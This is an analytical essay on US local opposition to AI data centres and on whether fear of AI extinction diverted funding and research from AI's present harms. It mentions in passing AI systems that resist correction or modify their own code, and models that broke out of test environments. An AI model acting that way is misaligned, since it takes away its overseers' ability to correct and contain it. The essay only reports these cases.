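In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker run by an AI company. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) notes that this was roughly as many as in all of 2025.

The $130 billion total includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so not all of it is lost investment. Clark and Halsey cite a Heatmap News count of only 25 data centres stopped in 2025, up from six in 2024. Schneier and Sanders add that opponents do best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead anyway. Clark and Halsey think connecting to the electricity grid is a bigger obstacle for the largest companies than getting local approval.

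A dispute can also go to a public vote, which differs from a planning board's decision because voters don't have to give reasons. Someone who hates AI can vote against a data centre without mentioning water. Yet *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan* reports that when voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban in 2026, the measure's stated aim was to "protect air quality, drinking water resources, and public health". Planning rules may therefore not be the only reason people talk about local harms. Campaigners may have reused arguments that had worked at hearings, or chosen ones that most of their neighbours already believed.

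### The reasons opponents give

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres locally, with 48% strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. A nuclear accident could do far more damage than a data centre, so physical danger alone doesn't explain the gap. Expected benefits might help explain it, since data centres create few permanent jobs.

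(The 48% is a share of all adults, so about two-thirds of opponents were strongly opposed.)

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22% of opponents mentioned quality of life, 20% living costs, 16% pollution and 14% negative views of AI in general. People could give more than one reason.

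If the 14% applies to the 71% opposed in March, about one American adult in ten opposes a local data centre and volunteers a dislike of AI as a reason. That is a substantial minority, but far more people named a local burden, and no planning rule prevented them from telling Gallup about AI. The true share worried about AI may be higher, because people asked about a building near their home will think first of how it would affect their home.

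Opposition was also more common among people who worried about the quality of the environment (78%) than among those who did not (52%), a gap of 26 points. The gap between people who did and did not worry about the supply and cost of energy was only eight points.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) describes a survey of more than 3,200 adults. Among both Republicans and Democrats, "water" and "power" were the most common words in the explanations given by opponents of data centres. When the survey listed five possible influences, including the development of AI, close to 80% of opponents said all five had affected their view. They may have many reasons, or it may just be easy to say yes to everything on a list.

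The survey also asked people who did not support a data centre how large a one-off tax rebate it would take to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would want more than $1 million. Settling for $10,000 looks more like bargaining over a local nuisance than opposing AI. But someone who fears AI might also take the money, since one town's refusal won't stop the technology.

### Did fear of AI drive the increase?

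Opposition to local data centres has risen without a matching rise in worry about AI, which suggests that data centres do not mainly stand in for AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share opposed to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between a survey in February and March and another in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. (The opposition figures are lower than Gallup's partly because people could say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea.)

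In the same survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed local data centres at similar rates, 64% and 60%, which is good evidence that many opponents have reasons unrelated to AI.

For everyone else, opposition to data centres could still be a stand-in for unease about AI. People who were already uneasy about AI in March may have learned by July that they could oppose a data centre, in which case opposition would rise while unease stayed the same. Clark and Halsey's earlier survey did find that moderate and heavy users of AI were more supportive of data centres. The link may have faded as opposition spread, or the two surveys may have measured use differently.

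*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) sorted 243 Reddit posts against data centres by theme. About 43% were about the use of scarce resources, 34% about secrecy and disputed approvals, 13% about political efforts to stop construction, and 8% about who profits and who pays. Posts in most of these groups used the same words, such as "water", "power" and "electricity", to make different complaints. For example, a writer in New Brunswick, Canada, asked why the province was trying to attract a 400-megawatt data centre while warning residents of blackouts, which raised the question of whether the government was being honest with people as well as a concern about electricity.

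This is what a stand-in would look like in ordinary conversation, although the method may exaggerate the overlap. Koyama and colleagues grouped short explanations that an AI model had written for each post, and they had told the model to count concerns about water and electricity as opposition. Some of the shared vocabulary may therefore have come from the model.

### The Caltech experiment

Clark and Halsey, at the California Institute of Technology, tested whether people would object less if they understood the quantities involved. In December 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 2,247 registered voters about a large data centre in their area. All read that a Microsoft site in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity in July 2022. A third read nothing more. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply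 seven typical golf courses for a month. The rest also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes, or a new aluminium smelter, for a month. Opposition was above 60%, and the comparisons made little difference.

With about 750 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to five points. YouGov also weighted the answers to match the electorate, which makes the results less precise. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so by a standard approximation the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5², or 1.25. That raises the smallest gap that can be distinguished from chance to about 5.5 points. A real effect would have to be almost eight points for the experiment to detect it four times out of five.

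Effects that large were unlikely even if people meant exactly what they said about water. If 60% of voters are opposed and 18% of those name water, as in Gallup's survey, then opponents who name water make up about 11% of all voters. Half of them would have had to drop their opposition after learning about the golf courses to produce a difference of 5.5 points. For an eight-point difference, nearly three-quarters of them would have had to do so.

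The comparisons may also have had opposite effects. Seven golf courses sounds modest, but 17 Olympic pools sounds like a lot, and 100,000 homes sounds enormous. Every group saw the raw figures, so the experiment can't show what effect those figures had. It also gave participants no information about whether their own area had water to spare.

The result therefore fits the view that water stands in for something else, but it also fits a public that has several sincere objections, or one that neglects quantities when it fears an outcome. It counts against the idea that most opposition comes from people not understanding how much 11.5 million gallons is. A company probably won't win over a town by comparing its water use with that of golf courses.

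### National water and local water

Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Water Fight Over Data Centers Is a Distraction* that the figures don't support the complaint about water. American data centres directly consume about 17.5 billion gallons a year, while California's almond growers use 1.3 to 1.6 trillion, or 70 to 90 times as much. Most larger estimates for data centres include water used by the power plants that supply them.

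Lyons also says data centres directly use about 0.3% of the nation's water supply. That percentage can't be right if his other figures are, because almonds alone would then take more than a fifth of the country's water. The comparison with almonds doesn't depend on the percentage, and it is a good reason not to fear that data centres will use up the country's water.

However, a town gets its water from a particular river or aquifer. The Iowa site's 11.5 million gallons in July comes to about 370,000 gallons a day, enough for roughly 1,200 homes at a typical 300 gallons each. That is a small share of a large city's water use, but a data centre like this would use as much as all the homes in a township of 3,000 people. July is also hot, so cooling needs are high and wells may be low.

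| | Water use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All US data centres, direct use | 17.5 billion gallons a year | About 1/70 to 1/90 of California's almond crop |
| Microsoft's Iowa site, July 2022 | 11.5 million gallons in a month | About 1,200 homes, or every home in a township of 3,000 people |

Local figures can also favour the developer. Meta estimates that its huge project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will use about as much water as the farmland it replaces. The estimate is the company's own, but a hydrologist could check it. Newer cooling systems that recirculate water also need very little after construction. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project partly because it might affect the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up, and nobody can judge from the national total whether their fear is justified.

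### A stand-in, an outlet or a distraction?

Lyons calls data centres "the visible stand-in for a more diffuse set of anxieties", including lost jobs, distrust of technology companies and loss of control. He allows that some of these may be valid but regards them as a different debate. He accepts that data centres can add to household electricity bills, though he blames years of poor energy policy more. Brookings quotes a similar but more sympathetic headline from the online magazine Vox: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

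Brookings, a centrist think tank, agrees that the data centre has become a proxy but sees that as a form of democratic feedback. It argues that people had no vote on whether companies should build AI, and that a data centre is the part of AI they can see and a local body can refuse. This explains better than Lyons does why people keep raising the "different debate" at planning meetings. If residents followed his advice and kept their worries about jobs out of these meetings, they might have trouble finding anywhere else to raise them. But Brookings relies mainly on other commentators to describe what opponents think, and Gallup's respondents mentioned AI much less often than that description suggests.

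Schneier and Sanders consider the local objections legitimate but worry that they obscure the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. They argue that the companies can withstand losing many proposals and would rather argue about construction than about what their products do to medicine, teaching or law. They suggest that the companies may be counting on this focus on construction, but offer no direct evidence of such a strategy. Their argument doesn't depend on the companies having one, because a town can win its case about water without making the company any less powerful.

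Many residents would say that all these commentators overlook the obvious reasons for objecting. Political scientists and organisers interviewed by Teirstein and Yoder describe recurring grievances about bills, water, noise, land and tax breaks, along with distrust of technology companies and their owners. The mix varies by place and party. Republican officials more often raise tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats more often raise the environment. A rising electricity bill is reason enough for someone to object, and the polls suggest that people with this concern outnumber those who are thinking mainly of AI.

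Comparing what opponents say in different forums would help to separate these groups. New York and Texas both paused permits for large data centres in 2026, and state legislatures, unlike planning boards, can debate jobs and corporate power. If opponents raised those subjects much more often before legislators than before planning boards, the boards' rules would probably explain the difference.

But wider rules don't guarantee a different outcome. European pesticide laws that took effect in 2011 required regulators to compare chemicals with safer alternatives, including non-chemical methods, which the approval system for modified crops had never done. Regulators began these comparisons in 2015, but van Zwanenberg reports that four years later they had not replaced any chemicals as a result. Some authorities have instead reduced the opportunities to object. Goochland County, Virginia, created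 a special zone for technology projects that avoids fights over individual approvals, so residents there may have no hearing at which to raise even concerns about water.

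## What the attention does to research priorities

Prominent claims can steer research on AI. Similarly, a planning board that hears about little except water will probably commission a study of water, even if its members care just as much about jobs. The town will then know more about its aquifer than about its residents' job prospects. In AI, people who worry about extinction and people who worry about the harms AI is already doing have accused each other of taking attention, money and staff from more important work.

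*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports critics' complaint that the extinction camp draws money and talent away from problems such as discrimination, and that it is better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential jobs. Some members of that camp deny that there is any imbalance. The two sides also disagree about whether one can gain resources only if the other loses them.

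### When is a shift a distortion?

A change in what researchers study may be an improvement. It is a *distortion* only if nobody can justify it by how large the problem is, how little others are already doing about it, or how much further work would help.

These three factors can favor different problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that biased software causes $10 billion of harm a year, research on it receives $100 million, and each 1% increase in funding removes 0.01% of the harm. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it prevents $1 million of harm. Online fraud causes $50 billion of harm and responds to funding at the same rate, but research on it already receives $1 billion. An extra $1 million is then only a 0.1% increase and prevents $500,000 of harm, so the money is better spent on biased software, even though it is the smaller problem.

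How big a problem extinction is depends on how likely it is. Someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million will disagree about whether shifting money toward extinction research distorts priorities, even if they agree on exactly how much was spent on what.

Attention to one fear can affect research on other problems in three ways. *Crowding out* occurs when one problem loses resources because another gains them, as critics suspect of jailbreak papers and of deepfake detectors built around politicians. *Spillover* occurs when one fear brings resources to other problems, as the grey goo headlines may have done for toxicology. *Redirection* means spending the same money on a different question, as when biologists who might have been studying tumour viruses tested containment instead.

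Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on research into AI's harms, and 40% of it goes to near-term harms such as discrimination. After a scare about extinction, the total rises to $200 million and the near-term share falls to 30%. Near-term work has lost a quarter of its share, while its funding has risen from $40 million to $60 million. A critic can truthfully cite the first change and a defender the second, but neither has shown what effect the scare had, because that depends on what near-term work would have received without it.

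| Near-term funding without the scare | Actual near-term funding | Effect of the scare |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $60 million | Spillover of $20 million |
| $60 million | $60 million | None |
| $75 million | $60 million | Crowding out of $15 million |

### Do warnings of extinction make people forget other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of such warnings on public opinion. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people online, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in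 the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be. The table shows how ratings changed among people who had read about extinction.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Clear after correction for many tests? |
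|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
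| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made extinction seem more possible, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. If anything, the first experiment suggests that reading about extinction also made people think AI slightly more capable of causing ordinary harm.

Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop had a P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures imply that the effect there probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which excludes the earlier drop. The two samples were not identical, though, because half the people in the second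 experiment were British.

Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had probably also seen plenty of news about extinction, which would reduce the effect of a few more headlines. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

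A rating scale also does not require participants to choose between worries. A participant can give both bias and extinction a nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but not that they settle what happens to funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

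Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst, ranking below those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

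The method measures only relative appeal, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some people. The test also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Still, given the results, it is hard to argue that fear of extinction was displacing all the public's other concerns in 2025.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and want stronger rules on AI, including rules to prevent catastrophe. They propose building demand for those rules by campaigning on jobs and children. Campaigners would then talk about jobs partly to get action on extinction, which reverses the usual pattern of safety claims standing in for wider fears. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when suicides linked to chatbots were in the news. If that news caused the rise, a present harm drew attention to regulating AI in general.

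### Room for only so many problems

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that social problems compete for space in public arenas such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings. In their view, this capacity, rather than the number of harmful conditions, determines how many problems a society recognises at once. The fall in coverage of other risks during COVID-19 fits their argument.

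News of extinction might displace news about biased software, or about something unrelated to AI, such as farming. The argument is not enough to predict which.

In autumn 2023, two governments responded to AI after months of headlines about extinction. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more catastrophic risks. An order can add a section for each subject, but the British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, had four round tables on risks. Three dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with other harms. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with those other harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies did the work.

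The groups that campaign on present harms do not seem to have lost money at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" were also higher after the risk of extinction from AI became news in spring 2023 than in the months before, although searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell.

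These figures make a sudden collapse in support implausible, but some crowding out is still possible. ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything to do with AI, so support for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the extinction headlines.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people indirectly, by helping the companies, which then distract everyone else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. Critics would have to show, for example, that hype and investment increased, or that technology executives became more prominent in policy debates. They would then have to show that talk of extinction caused these changes, and that the changes reduced action on present harms. The paper accepts that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well reduce such action. But executives in other industries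 also lobby for self-regulation, without any talk of extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists who examined the election deepfakes of 2024, used to find the distraction argument convincing. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought people working on safety and people working on ethics had often benefited from each other's policy efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

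### Who pays for safety research

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the main private funders of AI safety. The figures in the table date from 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
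| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses, some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another, and the $1 billion for Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is what it plans to give for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, private funding has probably at least doubled in a year. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total, so its judgement matters a great deal.

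Much of the money was on its way before September, so public alarm explains at most part of the increase. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round to applications in April, and Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million in July. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Coefficient Giving invited people to found new safety organisations, with up to $200 million or more available for the largest. A programme of that size takes more than a day to design, so work on it must have begun before the resignation.

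If safety funding grows, wealth from AI is a more likely cause than public alarm. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only part of that would go to safety. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that two of the largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily invested in AI. If public fear drove down the companies' share prices, safety research could therefore lose funding just when that fear was greatest.

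Money can also create attention. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley organisation close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Coefficient Giving also accepts applications for media projects. A graph of coverage and funding rising together would therefore not show which caused the other.

Work on present harms has its own donors. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Grants* (2026) offers $10 million for community projects on education, work and the arts. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 local non-profits that will share $50 million to explore how AI could help the people they serve. By contrast, the foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, but it had not published a list of them by November.

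These programmes are only two examples, so although they look small beside $1.85 billion, the comparison leaves out most of the field. Universities, governments and trade unions also pay for research on discrimination and jobs, and few of them call it AI safety. Without a total for that work, nobody can say what the near-term share is, let alone whether it has fallen.

### What researchers publish

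Published research on AI safety focuses on different risks from those in the headlines. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers directly about extinction, along with work on systems that change their own code or resist correction.

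Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation. They worry that identifying it with extinction risk could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and lead people who think extinction is unlikely to resist safety measures.

The review's method favours that conclusion to some extent. Its search terms included words such as "robust", which turn up work on noisy data, and it left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the writing on extinction appears. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The review is good evidence that extinction had not come to dominate the journals by then, but the search ended too early to show the later effects of the publicity.

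More recent counts come from *a genealogy of ai safety*, a history of the field based on 323 dated events and preprint searches. It finds 351 safety papers in 2021, 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. Papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, rose from 69 to 657 over the same period. Yet the history traces only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, compared with almost $97 million for evaluations, which test what models can do. It concludes that money and scientific attention rarely arrive together.

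That conclusion may be right, but the grant figures are too incomplete to support it. The history records $335 million in itemised grants to the whole field from 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Manifund reports for Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone. Grant figures also leave out the salaries that companies pay their own researchers, and Anthropic publishes a good deal of interpretability research. A topic that receives few grants may therefore still be well funded by companies.

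It is also hard to decide which papers to label as safety research. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and companies now use it to make nearly all commercial chatbots more useful. According to the history, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Counting these papers as safety research would make the field look enormous, while leaving them out would make a successful line of safety work seem to have disappeared.

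Many projects also serve both camps. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 lines of research that might reduce extinction risk and observed that most relevant work also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics. A method for explaining a model's decisions, for example, could help an auditor find discrimination and a researcher find a hidden goal, so neither camp loses when it is funded.

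Critch and Krueger also thought sensational, science-fiction coverage had deterred some academics from studying extinction at all, an effect that wouldn't show up in spending figures. If they were right, the coverage reduced serious research on the danger it was publicising, at least before 2020.

### From safety to security

In 2025 Britain and the United States changed the purpose of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government said its institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks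 and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

This redirected research, but the change doesn't fit the dispute over whether to prioritize present harms or extinction. Bias was dropped, while fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, were added. Research on controlling advanced AI continued in Britain under the new name. Manifund reports that the institute's Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The institute also kept looking for jailbreaks, and in April 2026 it found the first model able to complete a simulated 32-step network attack.

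Models had become much better at hacking, so the shift towards it is easy to defend. Dropping bias is harder to justify by the size or tractability of the problem. Even so, dropping it would not distort research priorities if other public bodies were already doing the work, since the institute's effort would then add little.

Public fear of extinction is unlikely to explain the change. President Trump had repealed Biden's executive order in January 2025, and his officials were hostile to rules they associated with censorship. Some people who worry about extinction reverse the usual complaint. They say work on present harms damaged work on catastrophe, because officials connected the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and came to distrust it. This claim is as hard to prove as the usual one.

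### What the alarm of autumn 2026 moved

Coxon's resignation in September had a visible effect on politicians. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within a week Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two more proposals, Kennedy's bill and a ban on superintelligence sought by Senator Bernie Sanders, but reports that some senators expected none of the three proposals to advance. Committees had already approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

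By 4 December, three other proposals had become the main ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this is in effect what the Trump administration already does. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would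 also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, although most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

That power to limit the pace is the best sign that the September warnings influenced the content of legislation as well as its urgency. Coxon and Evan Hubinger had warned specifically about AI that improves itself, and Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address this directly. However, another plausible cause is the summer's break-outs from test environments, which gave lawmakers evidence to respond to.

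If any of the three became law, research would probably shift toward evaluation, because companies would need people who could test models to a legal standard. Evaluation would then attract more money and staff than, say, studies of how AI affects wages. But the benefit could also reach people harmed in less than catastrophic ways. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and someone who lost their savings to a faulty AI agent might use that rule.

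Changes at the companies are harder to find. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but that was a government demand and the deadline has not yet arrived. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would use up a rare opportunity for regulation. On that reading, public fear gave the company a chance to seek rules it could accept.

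Some of the companies' support for outside research predates the alarm. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per project, appeared two weeks before Coxon's post. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support together with several philanthropists, dates from October 2023. It amounts to a little over $10 million, a small fraction of what private donors expect to give in 2026 alone.

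Promises made during an alarm may not last either. In July 2023, about five weeks after the statement on extinction, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Counting announcements would therefore overstate the 2023 alarm's lasting effect on safety research.

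### Did public fear help or distort safety research?

The attention arguably helped research. Before the publicity of 2023, safety research had few funders and produced a few hundred papers a year. Governments then set up institutes and hired people to test models. Much of that work also protects people from ordinary failures. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps support many of the same policies and share a distrust of the companies. In September 2026, groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen joined AI safety organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards. Frightening claims may have brought in people who would never have campaigned for better software testing.

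This case lacks evidence that public fear caused the increase in safety spending. Over the same years, AI became more capable, AI companies grew richer and more people used chatbots, and each of these changes gave donors and governments a reason to spend more on safety. For example, an official who had watched a model break into another company's computers could conclude that testing mattered without seeing a poll.

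The argument that fear distorted research depends on limits that remain even as the field grows. Summits have limited room, and experienced researchers are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's September programme automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a founder who wants to study wage theft by scheduling software has to look elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The harms in that gap would be underfunded even if every donor made a defensible choice.

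Talk of extinction diverts resources from work on AI's present harms only if some project on those harms would otherwise have gone ahead. A donor who cares only about catastrophe and finds no suitable project may give the money to malaria nets or keep it, rather than fund research on bias. Counts of staff would help, since a researcher can't work full-time on two problems, but they would have to include each person's previous field, because someone who moves from advertising to AI safety doesn't leave bias research with fewer people.

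Both sides could learn more from records that funders already have. Foundations rank applications, including those that narrowly miss out on funding. If they published those rankings, researchers could see whether equally good projects on present harms ranked lower after a scare. Researchers would also need to know about people who didn't apply because they expected to be turned down.

Sudden funding changes unrelated to public opinion offer another test. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a charitable fund that had become an important source of money for AI safety. If safety work had been crowding out research on present harms, hiring for that research should have become slightly easier afterwards. ChatGPT appeared the same month, which would make any effect hard to isolate, and the fund had given AI safety only about $32 million.
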